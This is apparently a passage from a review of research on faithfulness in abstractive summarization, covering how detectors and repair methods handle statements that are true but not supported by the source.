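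A model's stored knowledge doesn't always determine its answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which six models first answered questions from memory and then saw an unrelated passage before the same questions. In over 60% of cases, they no longer gave the answer they had learned. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a study in which attention heads that favoured memory and heads that favoured the document could switch roles when the conflict between the two sources changed slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not reliably keep a model to its source.

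Conflict may also be the wrong thing to study for many additions to summaries. According to *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026), summarisers often attend to the right words in the source and then infer more than the evidence justifies. "Their son Johnny" is an addition of this kind, since nothing in the conversation contradicts it. ReDeEP and TPA check a response only against the supplied document, so their results don't show whether true additions like "in Paris" and inventions like the bomb threat arise differently inside a model.

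## What knowledge does it take to identify a true but unsupported statement?

To identify a true but unsupported statement, a checker, whether a person or a program, has to judge whether the source supports the statement and whether the statement is true. Judging support requires reading the source closely, often with some common sense. To judge truth, the checker needs facts from outside the source, which it can remember or look up.

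Detectors built on current language models are fairly good at finding clear errors but bad at recognising true additions, which they mostly classify as supported. This is probably because the models learned the added fact in training and fail to detect that it is missing from the source.

### One sentence, two judgements

In one of the BBC articles that Cao and colleagues used, a dog walker found a panther chameleon "in the wooded area at Marl Park". X-rays showed that all its legs were broken, and it had to be put down. RSPCA Cymru, the Welsh branch of an animal charity, called the case an example of "an abandoned and neglected exotic pet". According to BART's summary, a chameleon found in a Cardiff park had been put down after its owners abandoned and neglected it.

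| Detail in the summary | Does the article support it? | What the checker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The chameleon was put down | Yes | Only what the article says |
| Its owners abandoned it | Yes | Common sense: a pet has an owner, and an abandoned pet is one whose owner has left it |
| The park is in Cardiff | No | Where Marl Park is |

A well-informed reader can infer from "Cymru" that the park is probably in Wales, but not that it is in Cardiff, so the article doesn't support "Cardiff". Cao and colleagues had to search online to confirm that the park is in Cardiff.

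Another BART summary in the same paper mentions a siege at "the Waverley cafe" in Sydney. Like "Cardiff", the name isn't in the source article, so it is unsupported. But the siege took place at a Lindt café, and only someone who knows the facts or looks them up can tell that "Waverley" is false and "Cardiff" is true.

Local knowledge can also make an unsupported statement harder to notice. Someone who lives near Marl Park would know at once that "Cardiff" is correct, but might not realize that the article never mentions the city.

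### Common sense that no rule can produce

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, the paper that introduced the FactCC detector, deals only with whether the source supports a statement. The researchers trained FactCC on about a million sentences, about half of them with manufactured errors such as swapped names. On 503 sentences from real summaries, it had a balanced accuracy of 74%. The same kind of model scored about 52% when trained on existing entailment or fact-checking datasets.

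The researchers read the sentences that FactCC had misjudged and found that most involved commonsense mistakes by the summariser, although these were less common in summaries than wrong names and numbers. They describe these commonsense mistakes as easy for people to spot but hard to define as a set of rules for creating training examples.

Two summaries in the paper suggest why. In one, a publicist, Angela Moore, is "back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren", although the article says this about the musician B.B. King. FactCC correctly rejected the sentence, which looks much like a name swap. The other summary describes "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41", but in the article Parler is a mother whom police accuse of leaving her quadriplegic son in the woods. The paper doesn't report whether FactCC caught this error. To make such an error on purpose, a program would have to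 identify the parent, the child and which of them faces charges, and a program that could do that would hardly need the training example.

Calling commonsense mistakes "easy for people" may be an overstatement. When three crowd workers judged each of 100 sentences, their agreement was only 0.16 on Fleiss's kappa. Agreement rose to 0.25 when workers could see passages that a version of FactCC had highlighted. These figures cover all kinds of error, so commonsense mistakes may have been easier, but untrained readers found it hard to judge whether a sentence was supported.

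### Facts stored in a model

Cao and colleagues built a detector, EntFA, that makes both judgements about each name, date or number in a summary. It uses the probabilities that two versions of BART assign to the entity, one without the article and one with it, and doesn't look anything up.

The first version is a masked language model, which fills in blanked-out words. It sees the summary with the entity removed and gives the prior probability:

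$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = \prod_{t=1}^{|e|} P_{\text{MLM}}(e^t \mid e^{1 \dots t-1}, c)$$

Here e is the entity, e^t is its t-th token, |e| is its number of tokens, and c is the rest of the summary. The second version is the XSum-trained copy described earlier, which also reads the article S. It gives the posterior probability:

$$p_{\text{pos}}(e) = \prod_{t=1}^{|e|} P_{\text{CMLM}}(e^t \mid e^{1 \dots t-1}, c, S)$$

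The article should contain little evidence for a wrong entity, so the posterior should stay low. A true addition often follows from clues in the article, which should raise the posterior. The average posterior was 0.76 for entities that the article supported, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones.

EntFA turns these numbers into labels with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Each entity is a point whose coordinates are its prior, its posterior, and a 1 or 0 for whether it occurs in the article. The classifier gives a new entity the majority label among the 20 closest entities that people have labelled. One classifier predicts whether the entity is supported, and another predicts whether it is true.

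Suppose an article about a statue in Portsmouth doesn't give the county or the date of the unveiling, and a summary adds "Hampshire" and "12 May". Given the article, the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "12" and 0.5 to "May" after "12", so the posterior for the date is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Entity | Prior | Posterior | In the article | Neighbours that are unsupported | Neighbours that are true | Verdict |
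|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hampshire | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | True but unsupported |
| 12 May | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 | Unsupported and false |

Cao and colleagues compared EntFA with two simpler methods. The first, word overlap, labels any entity missing from the article as both unsupported and false. The second applies those labels only if the entity is missing and its prior is higher than its posterior.

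| Method | Accuracy on support | Accuracy on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| Prior higher than posterior | 74.2% | 84.5% |
| EntFA | 93.1% | 91.0% |

EntFA's advantage over word overlap was in judging truth, where it scored almost ten points higher because word overlap calls every true addition false. That gap overstates how good EntFA is. Leaving out intrinsic errors, about 85% of the labelled entities were true, so a program that called everything true would have scored about 85%. EntFA beat that by about six points, and word overlap scored below it.

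EntFA also relies on different evidence for each judgement. Cao and colleagues removed one coordinate at a time and measured the change in F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Without the overlap coordinate, F1 for support fell from 91.9 to 74.8. Without the posterior, F1 for truth fell from 81.8 to 70.3. Removing the prior lowered each score by less than two points.

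The results are weaker when EntFA sorts entities into supported, true but unsupported, and false. It found 85% of the true additions but only 56% of the false ones. About four in ten of the entities it labelled true but unsupported were actually supported or false. An editor who kept every addition with that label would therefore keep many false ones.

Cao and colleagues also ran a larger check that did not need human labels. They searched the journalists' reference summaries for entities that a summariser had added. Of the 7,358 additions that EntFA classified as true, 50.5% appeared in the reference summaries, compared with 12.7% of those it classified as false. A true addition need not appear in the reference, so 50.5% is not an accuracy score, but the gap suggests that EntFA has some ability to distinguish true additions from false ones.

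The posterior measures how probable an entity is under a model, and a probable entity is not always correct. EntFA's models and the summariser they check are all versions of BART, and two of them were trained on XSum, so they may share the same errors. If a summariser wrote "Prime Minister David Cameron" for an article from 2020, a detector with the same outdated association could easily label it correct. A correct date may also get a low posterior just because it is hard to predict.

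### Detectors that know too much

A large language model stores far more knowledge than BART. Ding and colleagues tested several large language models as detectors on VeriGray by giving them the definitions of its classes and asking them to label each sentence. In the table, precision is the share of sentences flagged as unfaithful that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful sentences that the detector flagged.

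| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 90.1% | 21.3% |
| MiniCheck 7B, a small model trained for the task | 60.8% | 55.4% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 68.1% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 83.6% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

These scores leave out the Out-Dependent sentences, which are the true but unsupported ones, so they measure only how well a detector separates supported sentences from fabrications and contradictions. When Ding and colleagues looked at the Out-Dependent sentences separately, every language model they prompted in this way found few of them. GPT-5 with retrieval mostly labelled them as supported.

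Ding and colleagues suggest that the models use memorised facts without distinguishing them from facts in the document. For example, a model that has memorised what Jack Nicklaus's six green jackets mean can treat "won the Masters six times" as a paraphrase, as a golf fan would. The model needs the fact about the jackets to identify the summary as true, but it has to detect that this fact is missing from the article to identify the summary as unsupported.

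This explanation fits the pattern of mistakes, but Ding and colleagues didn't test it directly. They could have done so by comparing facts that a model knows with facts that it doesn't. If the explanation is right, the model should mistake the known facts for supported ones more often.

Showing a detector examples of human judgements helps with clear errors, but much less with true additions. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, in which a language model judges a summary after seeing nine other summaries of the same article and the errors people marked in them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%. The best result without such examples, also from o3-mini, was 68.8%.

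Those scores leave out summaries that the annotators labelled "benign" or "questionable". In a separate test, FaithJudge could also choose the label "benign", which covers most true additions. Of the 84 summaries that annotators labelled benign, it classified 51 as consistent with the article, 23 as unwanted errors and only 10 as benign. It also applied "benign" to 35 summaries that belonged in other classes. The researchers therefore use FaithJudge only for yes-or-no verdicts. The annotators often disagreed about what was benign, so their examples may not have given the model a clear rule.

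An explicit instruction might stop a detector from accepting statements just because they are true. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, told models to judge faithfulness to the source "even if the introduced information might be true in the real world". They tested the models on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries and other responses that older language models wrote from supplied material. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the unfaithful responses but wrongly flagged 28.8% of the faithful ones. Perplexity's decision model, which returns only a verdict and its probability, missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%.

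Because the prompt is strict and GPT-6 Sol has broad knowledge, some of its false alarms could be unsupported additions that RAGTruth's annotators overlooked or tolerated. It isn't possible to tell from the published scores.

The same paper treats conflict with real-world facts as a separate task. For this task, the models get the response and the user's question but no supporting document, so they have to rely on what they learned in training. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.6% at finding claims that contradict known facts and 82.1% at finding fabricated or exaggerated ones. Combining these scores with those from the test of support would not show how often the model would recognise a statement as both true and unsupported, because the two tests use responses from different collections.

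### Looking the fact up

A detector that doesn't know a fact can search for it. To test GPT-5 with retrieval, Ding and colleagues cut web pages into 3,030 overlapping snippets and used a keyword search to find the best three for each sentence. As the table above shows, balanced accuracy rose by about one point, mostly because precision improved. The percentages are consistent with a total of 300 unfaithful sentences. If that is the total, retrieval helped GPT-5 catch about three more of them and avoid about 20 false alarms.

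Retrieval also made GPT-5 more precise when it used the Out-Dependent label, but GPT-5 still found about the same share of the sentences that deserved it. This makes sense if GPT-5 could already supply many of the missing facts without retrieval, because a web page about green jackets is little help when the model has not detected that a sentence depends on a fact about them.

The search was also much easier than it would be in practice, because the snippets came from pages that the annotators had saved as evidence for the Out-Dependent sentences. The collection therefore nearly always contained the right page, and a close match was itself a clue that the sentence was Out-Dependent. A detector searching the whole web would have neither advantage.

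Outside evidence matters more in medical summaries for the general public, which often have to explain terms that a scientific abstract leaves undefined. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) had people with biomedical training label 2,740 sentences from 200 such summaries, all written by the researchers who wrote the original reviews. The annotators classified 44% of the sentences as explanations that add definitions, background or other new content. They could not match 66% of these explanations, or about 29% of all the sentences, to anything in the abstract. *PlainQAFact* assumes that the additions are true because the reviews' own writers made them.

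Their detector, also called PlainQAFact, first predicts whether a sentence simplifies the abstract or adds an explanation. For a simplification, it tests the sentence against the abstract with questions, as QAFactEval does. For an explanation, it also searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. One of the paper's examples mentions a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways. The abstract never uses the word, but the detector can confirm the explanation using the reference works.

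You and Guo tested the detector on the original summaries and on versions that GPT-4o had made false. They report the AUC, the chance that a true summary scores higher than a false one, which is 50% for random guessing.

| What PlainQAFact consulted | AUC |
|---|---|
| Explanations only: the abstract | 72.7% |
| Explanations only: the abstract and both medical sources | 81.0% |
| All sentences: the abstract | 94.3% |
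| All sentences: medical sources searched for every sentence | 93.2% |
| All sentences: medical sources searched only for explanations | 96.4% |

Retrieval helped with explanations, but using it for every sentence gave a slightly lower score than not using it at all, probably in part because search results can mislead the program. In one failure that You and Guo describe, it took its answer from an irrelevant passage. A detector therefore does better if it first identifies which sentences need outside evidence, which is difficult even for people. The annotators' agreement on whether a sentence was a simplification or an explanation was only 0.43 on Cohen's kappa, a measure like Fleiss's.

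PlainQAFact did worse on summaries by language models. On FareBio, which contains summaries by seven such models, its AUC was 66.1%, lower than that of most of the other methods tested. You and Guo blame this partly on incomplete labels and on having only 33 false summaries. But the better scores come from human summaries with artificial errors, so they may not carry over to the mistakes models make on their own.

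*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a news verifier that combines the source with outside evidence from the start. It splits a summary into claims and collects evidence for each one: the first 2,000 characters of the article, the openings of three Wikipedia pages and five web search results. Two language models read all of this together and rate from 0 to 1 how strongly it contradicts the claim. If the average rating is above 0.5, another model rewrites the claim.

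If a summary says the Portsmouth statue is in Hampshire, the claim should pass because that location can be confirmed in Wikipedia, even though it isn't in the article. Xie and Ni present this as an advantage, because a location that the article omits "becomes recoverable". That is reasonable for a system meant to make news summaries more accurate, but a claim that passes may still be unfaithful to the article.

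The measured gains were small. In a trial with 100 news summaries, a factuality score out of 100 rose from 81 to 82. Among the 57 summaries that contained a deliberate error, the average probability that the corrected summary followed from the accurate version rose from 21% to 25%. Xie and Ni also report that human ratings of reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5 on a sample of 50 summaries. That increase is hard to reconcile with their statement that the system changed only a small fraction of the summaries. If it had changed one in ten, each would have needed to gain about 3.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

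In the notation used earlier, D is the source and s the statement. If R is reliable text that a detector has retrieved, then

$$(D \cup R) \models s$$

shows that s is true, provided that D is accurate too. It doesn't show that D ⊨ s, because retrieving a page adds nothing to the source. A detector that pools D and R therefore can't tell a supported statement from a true addition. To separate them, it has to check the source alone before it adds anything else.

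| Does the source alone support it? | Does the source with retrieved text support it? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No need to check | Supported |
| No | Yes | True but unsupported, if both texts are reliable |
| No | No | False, or true but the search missed the evidence |

### When the checkers know different things

People also disagree about what a source supports, partly because they know different things. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a football example in which a statement and its source use different names for a team, "Red Devils" and "United". A language model treated the names as the same and judged the statement supported. Someone who doesn't know that Manchester United's nickname is the Red Devils might reasonably disagree.

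Seo and colleagues looked for such cases among 1,749 examples from 14 collections that researchers use to test detectors. They ran four language models on every example and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three automatic judges then assessed the models' reasoning, which left 344 examples for people to read. The readers found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all the examples) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%). The true totals could be higher, because nobody reread the examples where all the models agreed with the label.

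About 20% of the ambiguous examples, or 32, depended on outside knowledge, such as the fact that H₂O is water. Another 38%, or 60, were ambiguous because the source was incomplete or indirect. This group includes statements that give a person's full name when the source doesn't, like the one about "Mr Juncker". So true additions probably account for more than 20% of the ambiguous examples, but the published categories don't show how many more.

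These labels can change which detector looks best. MiniCheck ranked second of nine detectors before Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, and fifth afterward, behind several larger models.

On the ambiguous examples alone, OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4 out of 100 against the original labels, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5 and MiniCheck 30.9. Seo and colleagues suspect that the collections follow different unstated rules for unclear cases. The selection of examples probably matters too, because a capable language model had disagreed with the human label on every one, and other capable models are likely to do the same.

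The corrected labels may have a similar bias. The number of supported examples rose from 872 to 897 even though the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones, so most of the corrections must have changed "unsupported" to "supported". Two people approved each correction, and many of the original labels were no doubt wrong. But if a model had added a fact from memory and both people also knew it, the addition would now count as supported even though the source didn't contain it.

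## What do repairs aimed at names and numbers leave behind?

Many early attempts to make summarisers more faithful dealt only with names, dates and numbers. These repairs usually made the names in a summary match the source more often. They did much less to reduce statements that misuse names from the source, or additions that contain no name. Some also replaced a true addition with a false statement, because they handled every name missing from the source the same way, whether or not it was correct.

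The repairs date from 2020 to 2022, when researchers still fine-tuned a separate summariser for each collection of articles.

### Cleaning the training data

Nan and colleagues suspected that BART added names because its reference summaries contained names missing from the articles. They deleted every reference sentence that contained such a name. XSum's references have only one sentence each, so deleting that sentence meant dropping the whole example. This removed about a third of XSum's training pairs, leaving 135,155 of 203,540. CNN/DailyMail lost only about 300 of its 287,112 pairs, though some of its references became shorter.

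On XSum, the entity score rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.6 to 45.4. Nan and colleagues then also trained BART to mark the names in the article that belonged in the summary, but the entity score stayed at 98.2%. In another version, BART listed the important names before writing the summary, which raised the entity score to 99.0% but lowered ROUGE-1 to 43.4.

These scores come from the two-thirds of XSum's test articles whose references passed the same filter. The journalists had needed no outside names to summarize those articles, so the models were probably less likely to add any. Nan and colleagues also used automatic scores rather than people's ratings of the summaries.

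Their examples show a benefit and a cost. Before the cleaning, BART added the UK to its summary of the coffee study. Afterwards it wrote that the desire to drink coffee "may be encoded in our DNA". In another example, BART described "a cathedral in Surrey" before the cleaning and left out the county afterwards. The reference describes a 1960s cathedral with a £7 million appeal, which fits Guildford Cathedral in Surrey, so the cleaning probably removed a true fact.

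This may happen often, because the filter looks only for names, which are more likely to be true than added dates and numbers. In the labels by Cao and colleagues, most of the names that BART added were true, unlike most of the dates and numbers.

### Copying names from the source

Xiao and Carenini changed the way a summariser writes names. Their method, SpanCopy, lets PEGASUS copy a whole name from the article in one step instead of producing it token by token. At each step i, the model computes

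$$P_i = \text{softmax}\left(\left[(1 - p_i)\, g_i,\; p_i\, c_i\right]\right)$$

Here g_i holds a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and c_i holds a score for every name in the article. The gate p_i, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight copying gets relative to ordinary writing. The softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities.

The table gives entity scores for four collections. The "cleaned" columns are for models trained and tested only on examples where every name in the reference also appears in the source.

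| Collection | PEGASUS, all examples | SpanCopy, all examples | PEGASUS, cleaned | SpanCopy, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 41.2% | 41.9% | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 89.9% | 91.9% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Medical papers | 67.0% | 68.9% | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| Scientific preprints | 52.7% | 56.9% | 68.1% | 72.1% |

On the full XSum collection, SpanCopy gained less than one point. It makes copying easier, but the model can still write any name from its vocabulary, and training on XSum's references encourages this. On cleaned data, SpanCopy gained seven points. Cleaning alone made a much larger difference, although part of that difference comes from testing on easier articles.

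In the example of the Portsmouth statue, SpanCopy replaced "Hampshire" with "Portsmouth", which is in the article. A variant that also estimates which names matter most described a statue of a marine "marching across the Falklands during the Falklands War Memorial". Every name in that phrase comes from the article, but the phrase treats a memorial as an event. Xiao and Carenini report no human ratings, so it is hard to know how often copied names ended up in sentences like this one.

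### Choosing among several summaries

A summariser usually generates several candidate summaries and outputs the one with the highest probability under its model. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) presents a program called HERMAN that chooses a different candidate if that candidate's quantities seem better supported. HERMAN takes the article and a candidate, labels each date, sum of money or other quantity in the candidate as verified or unverified, and gives the candidate a score.

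In HERMAN's training data, the quantities in XSum's reference summaries were labelled as verified. Unverified examples were made by replacing a quantity with another of the same type from the article. However, about 55% of XSum's examples contain a quantity, while fewer than 16% of the test references contain one that also appears in the article. Many of the quantities labelled as verified must therefore be missing from their articles, at least in the same form.

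With BART, HERMAN raised ROUGE-1 from 44.6 to 44.8. Always choosing the shortest candidate raised it more, to 45.4, but those summaries contained fewer quantities on average (0.69, compared with 0.92).

Zhao and colleagues also showed three volunteers 37 pairs of summaries that differed in one quantity. The volunteers were unanimous on 19 pairs, preferring HERMAN's choice in 12 and the original in 7. The majority votes on the other 18 pairs split evenly. If the volunteers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur about a third of the time. In 21 of the 37 pairs, at least two volunteers considered both summaries equally unfaithful.

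In one of the seven losses, an article reported that a three-year-old girl had died in a car crash. BART's original summary had her age right, but HERMAN chose a candidate that gave her age as six.

In one of HERMAN's wins, the article said that Insurance Premium Tax would rise from 6% to 9.5%. The original summary said that car insurance premiums would increase by 9%, and the one HERMAN chose said they would increase by 9.5%. All three volunteers preferred the second summary, and its number does appear in the article. But the article gave 9.5% as the new rate of the tax, which was rising by 3.5 percentage points, and not as an increase in premiums.

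### Correcting a finished summary

In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) corrected names and quantities in summaries that BART had already written. When a name or quantity did not appear in the article, their program made alternative versions of the summary by replacing it with others of the same type that did. A classifier then chose between the original and the alternatives.

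The program changed 13.3% of BART's XSum summaries. Two expert annotators judged 95 of these before and after the change.

| Judgement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic addition | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic error | 1.7% | 29.1% |

This is the clearest human evidence that a narrow repair can work. It also shows that many of the extrinsic additions became intrinsic errors, which an entity score would not detect. Because the program did not change most summaries, the share of faithful summaries overall rose by only about five percentage points (13.3% of 35.7).

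Some changes made the summary worse. BART wrote that Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, had died at the age of 87. That was true but unsupported, because the number wasn't in the article, and the program changed it to 39, which was false. Another summary said that police had arrested three fugitives. That was faithful to the article, which implied three without using the number, but the program changed it to two, which was also false.

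Chen and colleagues conclude that making the names faithful doesn't guarantee a faithful summary, and that a full solution would need common sense and outside knowledge. They analysed the older systems in the study by Maynez and colleagues and found that between 57% and 80% of the unfaithful summaries, depending on the system, had an unsupported name or quantity, so even repairing all of these would leave at least a fifth of the unfaithful summaries untouched. Chen and colleagues' classifier identified between 38% and 62% of the unfaithful summaries, and did worst on the system with BERT, which was the best summariser of the four.

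### Which errors remain

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FRSUM*, had people count each type of error before and after a repair. Their method trains a summariser to resist similar names and numbers elsewhere in the article. Suppose s is a name or number in the reference summary, p is the text before it, and D is the article. For every other name or number a in the article, the model should satisfy

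$$P(s \mid p, D) > P(a \mid p, D)$$

Training penalises the model when an alternative comes too close to the right choice. It also disturbs the model's internal representation of the article, which makes the right choice harder to identify, so the model has to learn it more firmly.

Two annotators counted the errors in 100 summaries from each collection, using error classes from FRANK. The table gives their average counts for the T5 model with ordinary training and with FRSUM.

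| Type of error | XSum, ordinary | XSum, FRSUM | CNN/DailyMail, ordinary | CNN/DailyMail, FRSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 24.5 | 20.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Circumstance, such as a wrong date | 27.0 | 22.5 | 14.5 | 8.0 |
| Out of article | 35.0 | 35.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Relation, such as a wrong verb | 16.0 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Other | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

(The 20.3 is probably a misprint for 18.5. An average of two whole numbers has to end in .0 or .5, and 18.5 makes the paper's printed totals add up.)

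FRSUM reduced the errors it was designed for by about a fifth on XSum and about half on CNN/DailyMail. It did not reduce material from outside the article in either collection. Wu and colleagues attribute this to XSum's references, which contain a lot of such material. They also tested Chen and colleagues' correction method and CLIFF, which both had slightly more out-of-article errors on XSum than ordinary T5 (40 and 38, compared with 35). These small increases may not mean much, because annotator agreement on XSum was only moderate (kappa 0.45). The counts can also include additions that are true.

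One of Wu and colleagues' examples shows why that distinction matters. An article about the Rio Olympics says that a rider named Jung won on a horse called Sam, a late replacement for Fischertakinou, which had an infection. The two models summarised it as follows:

- Ordinary T5 credited the win to "Germany's Sam Jung", which gives the rider the horse's name.
- T5 with FRSUM credited an unnamed winner from South Africa, and wrote that "Greece's Georgios Fischertakinou was hampered by an infection".

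Wu and colleagues count an entity error and an out-of-article error in the first summary and only an out-of-article error in the second, so by their count the repair improved the summary. But the rider, Michael Jung, is German, so the repair removed a true addition. It also introduced a false nationality and described a sick horse as a Greek man.

### Rewarding true names

A repair could instead try to keep the true additions and remove only the false ones. Cao and colleagues attempted this with EntFA, their detector for names, dates and numbers. They ran it on XSum's reference summaries and then trained BART with a reward for each token a:

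$$R(a) = \begin{cases} -r & \text{if } a \text{ is part of an entity that EntFA labels false} \\ P(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

P(a) is the probability an ordinarily trained BART assigns to the token, and r sets the size of the penalty. The table compares ordinary training with the larger of the two reported penalties (r = 4).

| Measure | Ordinary training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
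| Entities that EntFA labels true | 82.8% | 92.5% |
| Entities that EntFA labels true but unsupported | 21.4% | 22.4% |
| Entities missing from the article | 42.0% | 32.8% |
| DAE score for support by the article | 34.6 | 40.8 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.1 | 43.0 |

The share of entities that EntFA did not label true fell from 17.2% to 7.5%. The score from DAE, which checks whether the article supports the relations between a summary's words, improved much less. This suggests that correcting the names did little to fix the rest of the sentence, but neither score is a neutral measure.

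EntFA's score is probably too favourable, because Cao and colleagues used EntFA both to give the rewards and to measure the result. BART may have learned to write names that EntFA accepts, including false ones. EntFA had also found only 56% of the false additions in the human-labelled summaries.

The DAE score, by contrast, penalizes true additions, which this training was designed to keep. A model that stopped writing false names but still added as many true ones could not get a perfect DAE score. Human ratings of truth and support would have shown whether the retrained model wrote fewer false names while keeping the true ones, but Cao and colleagues tested it only with automatic measures.

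Another result in the same experiment supports the cautious reading. Cao and colleagues also tried loss truncation, which drops the training examples a model predicts worst, regardless of the names in them. Dropping 70% of the data raised the DAE score to 38.8, a gain about two-thirds as large as that from reward training, but raised the share of entities that EntFA labelled true only to 84.1%. So a better DAE score doesn't require a large improvement in EntFA's score, and such an improvement doesn't seem to raise the DAE score much further.

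### Losing true additions

*CLIFF* shows what can happen to true additions when a summariser is trained to be faithful. It uses contrastive learning, which trains the summariser to represent correct and incorrect summaries of the same article differently. The correct summaries are the reference and a reworded copy of it. In the version that worked best on XSum, the incorrect summaries are ones in which the model had written a name or number with low confidence.

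Three annotators compared 100 of the resulting XSum summaries with those of ordinary BART. They rated the new summary more factual in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%, and the rest were ties. They rated it less informative in 13.0% of comparisons and more informative in 8.7%.

The annotators had a separate label, "world knowledge", for material missing from the article but confirmed by Wikipedia. For example, one BART summary gave the footballer Rooney's first name, Wayne, which the article had left out. After contrastive training, errors became rarer, but the paper also reports "slight decreases of world knowledge".

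The loss may have been small because of how this version chose its incorrect examples. BART gave "Wayne" a probability of 0.92 but gave only 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", a false addition in the same summary. A method that picks out low-confidence names will usually leave additions like "Wayne" alone, but one that rejects every name missing from the source, like the filter of Nan and colleagues, will reject them too.

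### Repairs that cover whole statements

Goyal and Durrett tried to remove every kind of unsupported material from training, without throwing away whole examples. They used their detector to find unsupported words in XSum's references and then ignored those words when training the summariser. In the notation used earlier for fine-tuning, this adds a switch m_t to each term:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} m_t \log P(r_t \mid r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, S)$$

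The switch is 0 if the detector finds token r_t unsupported and 1 otherwise. In the XSum example of the plane on a beach, the model would not be trained to predict "Portugal" but would still learn from the rest of the sentence. Unlike an entity filter, the method can also exclude an invented verb or description.

*CLIFF* tested the model that Goyal and Durrett had released and reported a ROUGE-L score of 30.4 on XSum, compared with 37.1 for ordinary BART. The released model also did slightly worse on QuestEval, which compares the source and summary by asking questions about both (32.3 compared with 33.1). This is weak evidence against the method, because the released model may have differed from the BART model used in *CLIFF* in other ways. QuestEval's correlation with the share of wrong words in XSum summaries was also only moderate, at −0.43.

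Filtering out examples with any unsupported claim can remove much of the training data. *mFACE* (2022) used an entailment model to check every reference summary in XL-Sum, a collection of news in 45 languages. The share that passed ranged from 28% in Punjabi to 69% in Japanese, and was below half in all but three languages. For Scottish Gaelic, the filter would leave only 557 of 1,313 training examples. The paper warns that summaries may become more factual but worse in other ways, because the model has fewer examples to learn from.

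*Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization via Data Distillation* (2024) reports a more encouraging result, in which a filter for several kinds of inconsistency performed better than one for entities alone.

A broader check can also mislead its users if it both selects the summaries and measures the result. The CLIFF researchers used FactCC to choose the best of BART's candidate summaries, and FactCC's score greatly exaggerated the improvement. On XSum, it rose from 23.9 to 38.5, while QuestEval's score didn't improve. The researchers found that some of the chosen summaries had peculiar wording that FactCC scored highly. The chosen summaries were still an improvement, since human annotators rated them more factual than BART's usual ones in 23.7% of comparisons and less factual in 4.7%.

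### The case for narrow repairs

*CO2Sum* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a narrow repair can provide much of the benefit of a broader one. Like Chen and colleagues, they argue that faithful names don't make a faithful summary. They trained BART on CNN/DailyMail with several kinds of incorrect summary. Those made by swapping only named entities raised QAGS, another question-based score, from 70.2 to 72.2. Their best method, which uses a language model to find any words that carry important facts, raised it to 73.2, so entity swaps alone provided about two-thirds of the gain. But QAGS questions are about named entities and noun phrases, so the score may favour repairs aimed at names.

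The share of errors that a narrow repair leaves behind also depends on the collection. Wu and colleagues found that entity and circumstance errors made up about half of ordinary T5's errors on XSum but over 90% on CNN/DailyMail. The case that such repairs are insufficient is therefore much stronger for summaries that add a lot of outside material than for those that mostly copy.

Narrow repairs also take little effort, and an editor can check them by searching the source. Neither HERMAN nor Chen and colleagues' program requires retraining the summariser, so in principle both could work with a current language model. The other methods change how a model trains, which users of commercial models can't do. They can more easily change the prompt, which roughly halved the share of unsupported statements in Tao and colleagues' study, whether or not the statements contained a name.

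Numbers seem the best target for repairs. Zhao and colleagues point out that a reader may not notice an invented quantity unless it is wildly wrong, and a wrong dose or sum of money can do harm. A strict check on numbers would also remove few true additions, because most of the dates and numbers that BART added were false or unconfirmed.

The examples suggest that such a check should flag a mismatch for a person to review instead of correcting it automatically. If Helmut Kohl's age had been flagged, an editor would have spent a minute on it, whereas the automatic correction gave his age at death as 39. But flagging would not help with "their son Johnny" or "who has diabetes", because neither contains a name or number missing from the source.

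## Should a true but unsupported statement count as an error?

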